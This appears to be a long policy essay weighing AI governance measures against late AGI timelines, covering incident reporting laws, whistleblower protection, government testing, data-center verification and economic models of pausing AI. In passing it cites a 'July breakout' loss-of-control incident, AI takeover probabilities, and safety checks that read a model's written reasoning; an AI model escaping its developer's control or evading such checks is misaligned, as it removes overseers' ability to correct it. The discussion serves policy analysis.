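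The concession matters even more if AGI is far away. California could receive so few incident reports through the early 2030s that officials would learn very little from them. Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses because crashes are too rare to learn enough from. An AI reporting system would likewise be far more useful during a long wait if it covered failures that happened to do no harm.

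The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* text drops the injury requirement, so any loss of control or unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights would count. Developers would report to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). One sponsor, Erin Houchin, cited the July breakout as the kind of event that should not be kept secret (statement published by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte). Another, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add language on containing models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

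The European Union's code of practice for AI developers already covers more ordinary harms. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules by the think tank CSIS, lists the code's reporting deadlines, which range from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for harm to health, rights, property or the environment. A reporting duty like this produces information even if nothing close to AGI appears for 20 years.

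A broader definition is harder to write, however. If a model counts as out of its developer's control whenever it ignores an instruction, trivial reports could overwhelm the office that receives them. If each company decides for itself what counts, it may leave out the awkward cases. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), criticizing a proposed framework for governing frontier AI, objected that there are no agreed ways to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement. It pointed to a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, which still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later. This is a good reason to start now, because another four-year argument over definitions would do far more damage if AGI arrived in 2028 than if it arrived in 2038.

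### What IFP would require and what it would leave voluntary

IFP wants five kinds of information from companies. Three consist mostly of research metrics: how capable AI is in general, how good it is at AI research, and how far each company has automated its own research. The last of these includes how often people check the AI's work, how much computing power goes to AI-designed experiments, and how far a company's internal models are ahead of its public ones. The other two are risk management, including incidents, and the documents that set out how a company wants its models to behave.

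IFP's first recommendation is that companies voluntarily publish the research metrics. Its second is that Congress protect whistleblowers and require companies to disclose their risk management practices, incidents and behavior documents. Disclosing the behavior documents would take OpenAI and Anthropic almost no extra work, since both already publish theirs.

IFP doesn't fully explain why the research metrics should stay voluntary. It argues that most leading companies in the United States and China probably already know the industry-wide technical facts, so publishing them would give away little. It also argues that the public interest in knowing how far each company has automated its research outweighs commercial secrecy. If both points are right, they support a legal requirement at least as well as voluntary disclosure. IFP makes an exception for cutting-edge breakthroughs that foreign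 rivals lack, and this exception may be what makes a legal requirement difficult. A legislature would have to decide which discoveries companies could keep secret before anyone knew what those discoveries would be.

A voluntary arrangement may work for a year or two, but it is a weak basis for a ten-year record. IFP's examples of openness date from 2020, when OpenAI described GPT-3 in detail, and 2022, when Google published how its models improved with more data and computing power. Companies have since become much more secretive. The metrics would be the best record of trends if AGI came late, but they are also what a company would be most likely to stop publishing once it had something to hide. A modest compromise would require companies to report a few of them, such as the gap between internal and public models, and let them report the sensitive parts only to the government.

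California's SB 53 already lets companies redact trade secrets and security details from published documents if they describe what they removed and why. It also exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risks from public records requests. These protections mostly address the concern that rivals could learn company secrets, but they somewhat reduce public scrutiny.

But companies have to keep the unredacted text for only five years. If AGI arrives in 2036, legislators and investigators might want to read what companies wrote in 2026, and the companies may have already destroyed the full versions. Keeping them longer would cost almost nothing.

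### Paperwork and outdated duties

Disclosure could become a formality over a decade. SB 53 requires a company to follow its own framework and sets a fine of up to $1 million for each violation, which gives the company's lawyers a reason to promise as little as possible. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue, and a false statement is lawful if the company made it reasonably and in good faith.

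Outside audits are the obvious remedy, and an earlier version of SB 53 would have required them from 2030. The Assembly committee lists this requirement among the provisions that supporters gave up, along with a maximum fine of $10 million. It was a strange provision to cut if AGI arrives late. The audits would have cost nothing in the 2020s, when the forecasters behind the short timelines expected AGI, and would have begun as the first companies' paperwork was becoming outdated. Illinois has since required outside evaluation, and the FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department license outside verifiers.

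The duties also fit the way companies build and sell AI today. A developer must publish its model report when it releases the model to outsiders. If it used its best system only internally for two years, it would owe the public no report on it, though California officials would receive their confidential summaries. The AI Incident Reporting Act, which Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced in June 2026, would help by requiring reports on some internal models. According to IFP, these include models that have shown, unprompted, that they can materially speed up or automate AI research. Developers would have nothing to report under this provision until a model showed that ability, so keeping it in force during a long wait would burden them little. LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) listed the bill as still in committee.

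### Protection for the people who know

Whistleblower protection is the best safeguard against empty paperwork, because employees can compare what their company publishes with what it does. Under SB 53, a developer may not punish or silence a covered employee who reports a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. If the employee shows that the report probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it and, in most cases, brief their directors every quarter.

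CSIS describes whistleblower protections as highly effective and cheap, and calls New York's decision to drop them a missed opportunity. This assessment reflects what safety researchers generally believe, and nobody seems to have measured the effect. The reasoning is still sound, because the protections cost very little in a year when nobody uses them and can expose ordinary dishonesty about today's products as well as a future catastrophe.

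California's version covers too few people. It applies only to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and the Legislature removed contractors during the negotiations. An engineer who discovers a danger while working on something else must rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct, and a dangerous project may be legal. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would extend protection to reports of security vulnerabilities and of dangers to public safety, public health or national security. The FRONTIER Act imposes reporting duties but does not protect an employee who reveals that a company broke them.

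Automation may weaken even a good whistleblower law. If AI does most of the research at a leading company, fewer employees will see what is going on, and those who remain may not understand it. This is a reason to have incident reports and audits as well.

### Which duties pass

Whistleblower protection remains sound on later timelines with the least updating, especially if it covers all staff and contractors, because it can apply to dangers to the public whatever technology causes them. A general duty to publish a safety framework, and to tell the truth about it, also remains sound, at roughly its current cost. It doesn't tie companies to a particular method, and customers and regulators can use the information now.

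Incident reporting remains sound if AGI arrives in the 2030s or later, provided it includes near misses and someone keeps the definitions current. In its present form, California's reporting duty would probably produce too few reports in a decade without serious incidents to be more than a low-burden precaution. Reports on internal models need the same updating, and the research metrics need it most, because a test that separates good models from bad ones in 2026 may be too easy to do so by 2030.

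The two states update their rules differently. California's Department of Technology must review the law's main definitions every year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the Legislature. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general make some of those changes directly. New York gave its new office broad power to write rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). New York's rules are therefore more likely to keep up with the technology over ten years, but this approach requires trusting a regulator with more discretion.

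## Government expertise, testing capacity and resilience

A company's incident report does little good if nobody in government can judge or act on it. Many forecasters and many of their critics therefore want governments to hire experts, test AI systems and make society more resilient. These measures mostly cost public money and restrict developers very little. If AGI arrives in the 2030s or later, the question is how much of what governments pay for now will still work by then.

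### A small federal testing office

In the United States this work falls mainly to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department that began as the Biden administration's AI Safety Institute. Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, which the House Science Committee approved unanimously in June, would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 through 2032, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money. Obernolte called that amount insufficient and offered an amendment for $100 million, but he withdrew it, admitting that nobody yet knew the right number.

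IFP asks for at least $84 million a year and 184 staff for CAISI, or about $457,000 per person. At that rate, the 2026 appropriation would pay for 22 people. IFP cares even more about what CAISI is allowed to do. It wants the office to station staff inside the AI companies, hire outside testers, pay for security work at the labs and have a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official.

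At $84 million a year, CAISI would cost $840 million over ten years and nearly $1.7 billion over twenty, before inflation. If AGI is that far away, the office has to justify the expense by testing models that fall short of AGI and advising the agencies that handle cyberattacks, disease and financial risk. It probably could, because officials need expert advice to make good decisions about models like Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which has unusually strong hacking abilities and whose deployment the government restricted in 2026.

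### Tests wear out faster than testers

Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, when the best systems score too high to be distinguished. At that rate, a government that bought a set of tests in 2026 would need about five generations of them by 2036. Some questions also leak into training data. Sarma and colleagues would rather fund a permanent process outside the labs that adds new questions every month, generates some tests only when they are needed and keeps others secret.

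Tests can also become obsolete as AI changes. Some safety checks rely on reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, and these would be useless for a system that didn't reason in words. People who know how to design a test can design another one for the new system. Their security clearances, working relationships with companies and records of past results also keep much of their value. But expertise fades if people stop using it, so a government can't build a testing office in 2027, close it and expect to have the same expertise when it reopens the office in 2035.

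### Checking what a data center is doing

An international agreement to slow AI research would need some way to check that the other side was keeping it. With today's technology, IFP warns, that would mean large-scale inspections or shutting down data centers. Researchers are working on less intrusive methods:

- Meters could record a data center's power draw, which gives clues about whether its chips are training a model or serving customers.
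- Secure hardware inside the chips could support claims about how their owner uses them.
- Inspectors could rerun a small sample of the computing jobs and compare the results with what the owner declared.
- A trusted AI system could examine confidential data, report only whether the owner had broken the agreement, and then lose its memory of everything else.

None of these methods is mature, and barely 50 people worldwide work on them, a count IFP considers optimistic. IFP wants government and industry to form a consortium to fund prototypes, prizes and a pilot data center. In one proposed contest, teams would make mock agreements about their computing and win prizes for cheating undetected or for catching a cheat. The ideal cluster for building prototypes might cost tens of millions of dollars.

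Verification technology would be of little use if nobody ever signed an agreement, though IFP suggests companies could also use it to prove to one another that they aren't training models on dangerous virology data. A long wait would help the chip-based methods, because designers need time to build them into new chips and owners need time to replace old ones. The test equipment bought in 2026 would be obsolete by then, but engineers would still have what they learned from trying to break it.

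Cheaper training is a bigger problem. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, argue that monitoring data centers becomes less practical as the cost of training falls. By 2040, meters in the largest data centers might still detect the most ambitious projects, but they would miss someone using a much smaller facility to reproduce a dangerous model from 2032.

### Secure software and defenses against disease

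According to IFP, Chinese models and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best American ones by about eight months. IFP also estimates that AI's hacking ability doubles roughly every five months, which would mean almost a thirtyfold increase in two years. It therefore wants defenders to use advanced AI to fix software before attackers can exploit it. One proposal is a three-year national effort to find and patch flaws in open-source code. Another would use AI to translate hundreds of millions of lines of old code into Rust, a programming language that prevents many common memory errors.

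Rewriting code in Rust should bring lasting benefits. If Rust rules out a type of error, attackers can't exploit it in the rewritten code whatever kind of AI they use, and the owners benefit every year from fewer ordinary break-ins. Patching is less durable because programmers keep writing new code with new flaws. Rules for detecting this year's attacks become outdated fastest.

IFP recommends that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention spend $80 million a year on an early-warning system for disease. Laboratories would sequence the genetic material in samples from travelers, wastewater and clinics, which can reveal a pathogen that nobody was looking for. IFP also recommends requiring companies that make DNA to screen customers and orders, and funding stockpiles and standby factories.

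The evidence that AI helps novices make biological weapons is disputed. IFP says the measured effect was not significant as of mid-2025, though models have improved on every biology benchmark since. The early-warning system would be useful either way, because it would also detect natural outbreaks. Screening rules and trained laboratory staff could remain useful for decades. But respirators and medicines expire, so a stockpile needs money every year.

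### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor made the best-known case for this kind of policy in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They expect AI to change society gradually, as electricity did. They argue that estimates of AI risk vary by orders of magnitude because forecasters have neither comparable past events nor a precise model to work from. In their view, governments shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of such estimates, and should prefer policies that remain helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong.

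"AI as Normal Technology" argues against limiting who can obtain powerful AI. The knowledge needed to build it is already widespread and the cost keeps falling, so enforcement would have to become harsher over time. Restrictions would also leave more people dependent on the same few models, and a flaw in one of them could then affect everyone. Computer worms spread widely in the 2000s partly because so many machines ran Windows. A country that relied on restrictions would also be poorly protected if someone stole or leaked a model.

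Narayanan and Kapoor extended the argument in 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They argue that nuclear controls were at least partly enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium, but AI has no equivalent bottleneck, and rival states can match the best models within months. They accept that restricting access may help briefly by giving defenders time to prepare. They add that earlier automated tools could find software vulnerabilities far faster than people can, and defenders ended up using those tools to improve security.

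Narayanan and Kapoor describe three groups of "no regret" measures. The first protects institutions that AI may weaken, such as a free press. The second builds knowledge and capacity, including technical expertise in government. The third consists of direct protections, such as early-warning systems and legal safeguards for independent researchers. Narayanan and Kapoor put open model releases and competition among regulators in a separate group, because these could make a superintelligence harder to control. They would still pursue these policies cautiously while preparing to change course, but that preparation offers limited protection with open models, since nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

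Their argument is most convincing when the danger is many people misusing already widely available AI, and much less so when it is one company losing control of a system far more capable than people. Secure hospital computers would help in the second case, but they wouldn't be enough.

### What the two camps agreed on

In November 2025, Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Narayanan and Kapoor wrote with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. The article is the best direct test of which measures people can accept while disagreeing about when AGI will arrive. The three *AI 2027* co-authors had median forecasts of 2030, 2035 and 2033 for "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least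 50 years. The article grew out of a two-day workshop where participants from both sides looked for strong disagreements about the near future and found none.

All five wanted governments to build the expertise to track AI and to help evaluate models, especially where national security is at stake. They agreed that developers should have to disclose their safety measures, that whistleblowers and independent researchers need better legal protection, and that AI should not control critical systems. They also wanted governments to watch for a secret intelligence explosion. They wrote that independent auditors should test systems during and at the end of training, which goes further than California's SB 53.

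Narayanan and Kapoor still disagreed with *AI 2027* about what happens as AI approaches human ability. *AI 2027* predicts that automated research will speed up progress dramatically and that methods of control other than alignment will fail as AI becomes superhuman. On this view, it is essential to solve alignment, the problem of getting AI to act as people intend. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the need for real-world experience to limit the pace of progress, and they have more faith in other controls.

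Narayanan and Kapoor also interpret test results differently from the *AI 2027* authors. All five thought AI might saturate most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. Narayanan and Kapoor think this wouldn't show that the underlying jobs were easy to automate, because the benchmarks measure them poorly. The *AI 2027* authors accept that there is a gap between benchmarks and real work, but treat some benchmarks as important evidence about how soon AI could take over AI research. Both sides could therefore believe a result published by CAISI and still disagree about whether to act.

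It is also fairly easy to agree on proposals this general. The article includes no budgets and no proposals for licensing, chip controls, verification technology or a slowdown. It is good evidence that expertise, disclosure and audits make sense on either view, but it doesn't show how much to spend on them.

### Can resilience beat a head start?

*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that being resilient could matter more than being first. Brian Jackson, a RAND researcher, compares the competition to a sprint followed by a marathon. The first country to develop advanced AI gets benefits over time, but also continuing harm from accidents, misuse and social disruption. A country that gets the technology later and suffers less harm could eventually be better off.

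Jackson illustrates this with a runner-up whose costs are 5% lower than the leader's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI brings each country benefits of 100 a year and that the leader starts three years earlier:

| Leader's yearly costs | Leader's yearly net benefit | Runner-up's yearly net benefit | Years from the leader's start until the runner-up overtakes |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 80 | 81 | 243 |
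| 50 | 50 | 52.5 | 63 |
| 90 | 10 | 14.5 | About 10 |
| 98 | 2 | 6.9 | About 4 |
| 102 | −2 | 3.1 | Ahead throughout |

A 5% advantage therefore makes up for a three-year delay within a decade or so only if AI's harms nearly cancel out its benefits. Jackson likewise says resilience matters more as the damage gets worse. If AI is mostly beneficial, resilience is still worth funding, but it won't make up for the delay within any period that governments plan for.

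Jackson's argument also requires that the runner-up get equally useful AI and that the leader not learn to reduce its own costs. Most importantly, the leader must be unable to use its head start to shut everyone else out. Jackson deliberately sets aside the most extreme outcomes, but someone who expects an intelligence explosion would say that three years is more than enough to win permanently. His argument fits a world of slow progress much better, because countries would have decades to use AI and no single breakthrough would end the competition.

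Some of his recommendations would become more expensive during that time. For example, he wants power grids and emergency services to keep ways of working without AI. This is fairly easy while experienced staff remember the old methods, but after 15 years a utility would have to train people in a slower system kept only as a backup.

### Whether the capacity would last

A government that builds capacity early may later cut it, interfere with it or leave it with nothing to do. Congress has so far resisted some cuts. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *FY26 CJS Conference Bill Summary* records the rejection of a proposed $150 million cut to research and standards work at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency. For fiscal 2027 the administration asked for $17 million more for AI, including CAISI, but NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) shows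 funding for its laboratory programs falling from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. CAISI could gain money while losing some of the expertise around it. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026) was still a draft awaiting committee action on November 12, six weeks into the fiscal year.

Political control looks like the more immediate problem. CAISI's director resigned in July 2026 after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). By November the office had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). The office's connection to the White House is informal. According to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center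 for AI safety are reporting* (2026), officials had recently been asked to report to a White House office.

This exposes a difficulty in IFP's plan, though it doesn't prove that anyone has altered a test result. A direct line to senior officials lets experts influence the White House, but it also lets the White House influence them. A duty to publish results would help outsiders notice interference. Britain's AI Security Institute, by contrast, publicly reported a security incident of its own in 2026.

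The office could also end up idle, since it depends on companies' cooperation. A June 2026 executive order asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release, according to Cameron's *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (2026). CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the administration finished a voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by September. Companies may well lose interest in a voluntary arrangement if several years pass without a serious incident.

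California's pandemic preparations show how emergency capacity can be lost during a quiet period. In 2006, worried about bird flu, the state began spending more than $200 million on mobile hospitals and a stockpile of ventilators and masks. It stopped paying for their upkeep in 2011 during a budget crisis, saving at most about $5.8 million a year, less than 3% of the original cost. By the time Covid arrived in 2020, the state had given much of the equipment away and let many of the masks expire.

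Resilience is especially hard to sustain over a long wait because many people have to keep doing their part. Narayanan and Kapoor note that it needs legislation, funding and cooperation among agencies, whereas a president can impose some restrictions alone. Secure software and disease monitoring are more likely to last than an emergency stockpile or an unused verification system, because people who rely on them every day would complain if they disappeared.

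## Pauses and slowdown mandates: the cost of starting too early

Disease monitoring and safer software do some good every year. A pause in AI development does most of its good only if dangerous AI is on the way, but it deprives people of useful AI either way. In the earlier worked example, the large yearly loss from an immediate slowdown was simply an assumption.

Opponents of an early slowdown expect it to have serious drawbacks for four reasons. People lose a year of AI's benefits for each year of delay. Safety researchers learn less from a year of studying weak models than from a year of studying nearly dangerous ones. A country can use up its lead over its rivals, and its political support for a pause, only once. And chips that accumulate during a pause may make AI advance faster once the pause ends.

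### What people lose by waiting a year

About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases that a superintelligence might be able to cure. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) uses this figure to argue that not building superintelligence is also dangerous. He compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal illness.

In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left to live, and a successful superintelligence would raise that to about 1,400 by keeping everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching it immediately has a probability x of killing everyone, the launch raises life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, so x can be as high as 97%. The limit is this high mainly because of the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk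 would be 33%.

Bostrom then lets people wait while safety research lowers the risk. The best wait, in years, is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if the result is negative. Here p is the chance of catastrophe if the launch happened today, r is the rate at which research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, 1/40 and 1/1,400. Roughly speaking, waiting pays as long as another year of research lowers the risk by more than a person's chance of dying in that year. If the risk starts at 50% and research cuts it by 10% a year, the best wait is 9.4 years. At 50% a year it is 3.9 years, since the job is soon done, and at 1% a year it is zero, since waiting achieves so little.

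The death rate in this model is too high for judging short delays. At Bostrom's rate of one death per 40 people a year, about 200 million people would die each year, more than three times the real number. The rate gives the right average lifespan, but most people die old, so fewer than 1% of those alive today will die in the next year. For a risk that starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, using the actual death rate lengthens the optimal delay from eight months to about 11 years, though the aging of today's population would shorten that somewhat. Bostrom's conclusion that delays should usually be short therefore depends in large part on this simplification.

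Bostrom also counts only people alive now in his 2026 paper. In 2003 he showed that someone who cares equally about all future generations could accept a very long delay if it made extinction less likely. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the 2026 paper's accelerationism abhorrent, though Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) weighs higher incomes against the risk of extinction. He first supposes that AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year and has a 1% chance of killing everyone in each year of use. How long people should use it then depends on how quickly extra income loses its value as they get richer. If every doubling of income is worth the same, they should use the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra income loses its value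 somewhat faster, they should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should never start.

In a second model, Jones replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble at launch. If the value of extra money declines at the faster rate, people should accept a risk of at most 4.9% for 10% growth, and at most 7.1% even for infinite income. But if AI also halves the death rate, the limit rises to 29%, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra money does.

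Jones's model treats the risk as fixed, so waiting doesn't improve safety, although he notes that it may be best to delay until research can't lower the risk any further. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* (2024) adds the option of a pause. A correction to its code in August 2025 showed that some pauses were worthwhile.

Both Bostrom's and Jones's formulas imply a price for each year of delay. As a share of the total value of a successful launch, it comes to the following, using the faster decline in the value of money for Jones:

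| Assumptions | Value lost by waiting a year |
|---|---:|
| Bostrom: lives of 1,400 years after launch, and 1 person in 40 dying each year before it | 2.4% |
| The same, with the actual death rate | 0.7% |
| Jones: 10% growth and half the death rate | 0.6% |
| Jones: 10% growth only | 0.2% |

The highest figure is 12 times the lowest, and other reasonable assumptions would widen the range. For someone who gives full weight to millions of years of future generations, the loss is close to zero unless some other catastrophe happens in the meantime. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) considers that possibility, and Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational to accept an AI risk of a few percent.

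If the launch would otherwise be nearly safe, the same percentages show that a year's wait must lower the chance of catastrophe by between 0.2 and 2.4 percentage points to be worthwhile. If the launch is more dangerous, waiting sacrifices less, because the expected benefit is smaller. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* supposes, for illustration, that a full-speed AI takeoff carries a 75% chance of AI takeover, and that a well-run American slowdown, which might last about a year, could lower this to around 40%. That 35-point reduction would far exceed even the highest percentage in the table.

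The benefits lost to delay are a weak argument against slowing down if you think AI is very dangerous and a year of delay would help a lot. It is harder to say whether a year of delay in 2027 would help nearly as much as one just before the danger arrives.

### When a year of safety research does the most good

Bostrom thinks safety research would speed up greatly once AGI existed but before anyone deployed it widely, because researchers could study the real system instead of guessing about it and use it to help with their work. In his illustrative scenarios, research reduces the risk by 5% or 10% a year before AGI arrives. The rate then rises to 70% a year for about four months, drops to 25% a year for the next year, and slows further as researchers run out of easy problems.

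On these figures, the risk would fall by nearly half in the first 1.3 years after AGI. Before AGI, at 5% a year, the same reduction would take more than 12 years. A government that could pause only once should therefore wait until AGI arrives.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also has results for different arrival dates. This table gives the best length of a pause, in years, once AGI is ready, if research lowers the risk by 5% a year until then:

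| Years until AGI | 20% risk if launched today | 50% risk | 80% risk |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

The pause generally gets shorter as AGI gets further away, because researchers will have had longer to work by the time it arrives. When Bostrom also lets people speed up AGI development, they often should, an approach he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." For example, with AGI 10 years away and a 50% risk today, the best plan is to build it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years.

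The model has no option to slow the approach to AGI, so it can't directly test an early slowdown, but his figures give a rough estimate of its effect. Suppose launching today would carry a 50% risk and research cuts the remaining risk by 5% each year. One extra year of research would then lower the risk at launch by about 2.3 percentage points if AGI is 2 years away and 1.2 points if it is 15 years away.

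Both gains are larger than three of the four losses in the earlier table, so an early pause could be worthwhile even though a later one would be better. An early pause is a mistake only if it does a lot of other harm or prevents a later one.

Another cost does rise the further away AGI is. If a pause in 2027 sets AI development back a year and companies never catch up, people will have weaker medical and scientific tools every year from 2028 until AGI. If the year-long pause instead starts once AGI is ready, people can use all the weaker systems in the meantime.

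The AI Futures Project agrees that time is worth more late in an intelligence explosion, when the risks are higher and smarter AI can help with safety research. But these estimates of how quickly research will progress are guesses. Bostrom's burst of progress also requires that people can contain an AGI while they study it, that it is honest enough to help, and that companies will wait.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, doubt all of this. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they argue that early AGIs may be neither controllable nor good enough to solve the hard problems quickly. More capable AGIs would be more likely to solve them but more dangerous to build. They concede that automating safety research might work if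 companies were much more cautious than they are today, but consider it an irresponsible gamble.

### Learning how dangerous AI is

A delay might also help people find out whether the danger is real. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, models an economy where each industry can switch to a new technology. The technology may turn out to be disastrous, and an industry that has already switched may be unable to go back. People don't know whether there will be a disaster, but each year without one makes them more confident that there won't be.

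An industry should therefore switch to the new technology only if the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with it after a disaster. The best path is to start with the industries where the potential damage is lowest and add the others gradually. Under reasonable conditions, adoption is slow at first and speeds up once people are fairly sure the technology is safe.

Acemoglu and Lensman find that people should adopt a faster-growing technology more slowly if its potential damage is large. More capable technology can do more harm, and a short delay matters less when the future will be much richer. This weakens the argument that AI is too valuable to delay.

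Suppose people think there is a 50% chance that the technology can cause a disaster, and that if it can, the disaster has about a 10% chance of happening each year. After 10 years without a disaster, the probability that the technology can cause one falls to 27%, and after 20 years to 12%. So a long wait without a disaster would justify faster adoption. But 10 safe years with weak AI are only reassuring about AGI if AGI's dangers would have shown up in the weaker systems, and many people worried about superintelligence think they wouldn't.

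The main assumption is that people learn just as quickly however little they use the technology. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* reverses this assumption. If people learn about AI's harms by using it, they should generally adopt it faster, especially if they can stop later. Acemoglu and Lensman also write about where people use a technology, and they advise keeping it out of the most vulnerable industries until it seems safe enough. A government could do that without stopping anyone from training a better model.

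In *Technology Speed Limits*, Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo allow for both kinds of learning. They find that the regulator should limit how fast companies scale up a technology and adjust the limit as evidence comes in. This rule gives the best guaranteed result whatever the companies privately know, and it is the only such rule that a regulator would always have reason to keep following. An adjustable limit suits a long wait much better than a pause of fixed length, because it can be loose while AI seems harmless and tightened later. The proof doesn't establish how tight the limit should be today, since that depends on how dangerous the regulator thinks AI is.

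Koh and Sanguanmoo also consider what happens if people can make the technology safer over time. They assume that safety work gets no easier, and may get harder, as the technology scales up, whereas Bostrom assumes a burst of safety progress when AGI arrives. If Koh and Sanguanmoo are right, some of the best time for safety work may come before AI is very powerful.

### Spending a lead and political support

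A country can slow down alone only for as long as it stays ahead. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months. It thinks China would take around a year to catch up if the United States halted, because Chinese companies rely heavily on American models and algorithms. Scher and colleagues put the catch-up time at about six months. If the United States used up its lead by slowing down in 2027 and the dangerous period began in 2029, it might be unable to slow down again.

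This assumes that a lead saved now will still be there later. If American companies have poor security, racing ahead may give China better models to steal. The AI Futures Project therefore suggests that slowing down while improving security could increase the lead when it matters. If AGI is 10 or 15 years away, there is even less reason to save a lead of a few months, since it will probably have grown or disappeared by then for other reasons. But giving up the lead that early would also do little for safety.

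Political support may be harder to replace. Carl Shulman, a longtime AI risk researcher, has argued that pushing for a pause too early could spoil the chance of agreeing on one when AI is improving extremely quickly. Bostrom similarly warns that if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again. He also worries that a short pause could become permanent because there is always some reason to wait a little longer.

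Holly Elmore, who leads the protest group PauseAI US, rejects the idea of saving up support. In replies to Elmore (2025), *Enough about AI timelines*, she argues that talking about a pause early gives people time to get used to the idea, so they are more likely to demand one after a frightening accident. She expects her movement to gain influence by campaigning. Another participant quoted AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger as saying that American presidents who get bills through Congress tend to find the next ones easier to pass.

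Hubinger's evidence supports campaigning early, or passing a modest law early, more than it supports halting AI early. A president who passes a popular law looks successful, but a government that halts AI for two years, raises the price of some services and then can't point to any disaster it prevented may look foolish.

Another commenter argued that governments probably won't agree to a pause until the public is much more worried about AI, by which time the dangerous period may well have begun. If so, an early campaign mostly prepares people for a later pause. But unemployment or a cyberattack could also alarm the public long before AGI, so the need for public alarm isn't a very reliable safeguard against pausing too early.

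### What happens when a pause ends

If companies keep making chips and improving algorithms during a pause, they will be able to train much stronger models when it ends. Bostrom calls this an overhang. The AI Futures Project compares the extra computing power to "dry tinder" that could cause a very fast takeoff if an international agreement collapsed. People would also have had no chance to get used to models of intermediate strength.

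Suppose the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year during a five-year pause. Companies would have 32 times as much computing power at the end. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. If that also continued, the computation needed would fall by a factor of 243, and the combined effect would be like having almost 8,000 times as much computing power. A sudden jump of that size would be far more dangerous than the same progress spread over five years.

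These figures are probably too high, because investors would buy fewer chips if companies couldn't use them to train better models. They are also based on a government lifting every restriction on the same day, though it could raise the limits gradually. But it can do that only if it is still in control. If one country leaves a treaty, the others may feel they have to use all their chips immediately. Under AI 2040: Plan A, each side could destroy the other's computing power if that happened.

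The backlog of chips and algorithms is mostly a problem for long pauses. It matters much less for a one-year American slowdown, which couldn't last long anyway because of competition from China. It would be worse for an indefinite international pause that began in 2027 if AGI would otherwise arrive in 2040, because the backlog would have many more years to grow.

Opponents of a pause can't count both the backlog and the lost benefits in full. If companies quickly catch up when the pause ends, people lose the benefits of better AI for only a few years. If companies never catch up, people lose more, but the backlog doesn't cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities.

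### The case for stopping well before the danger

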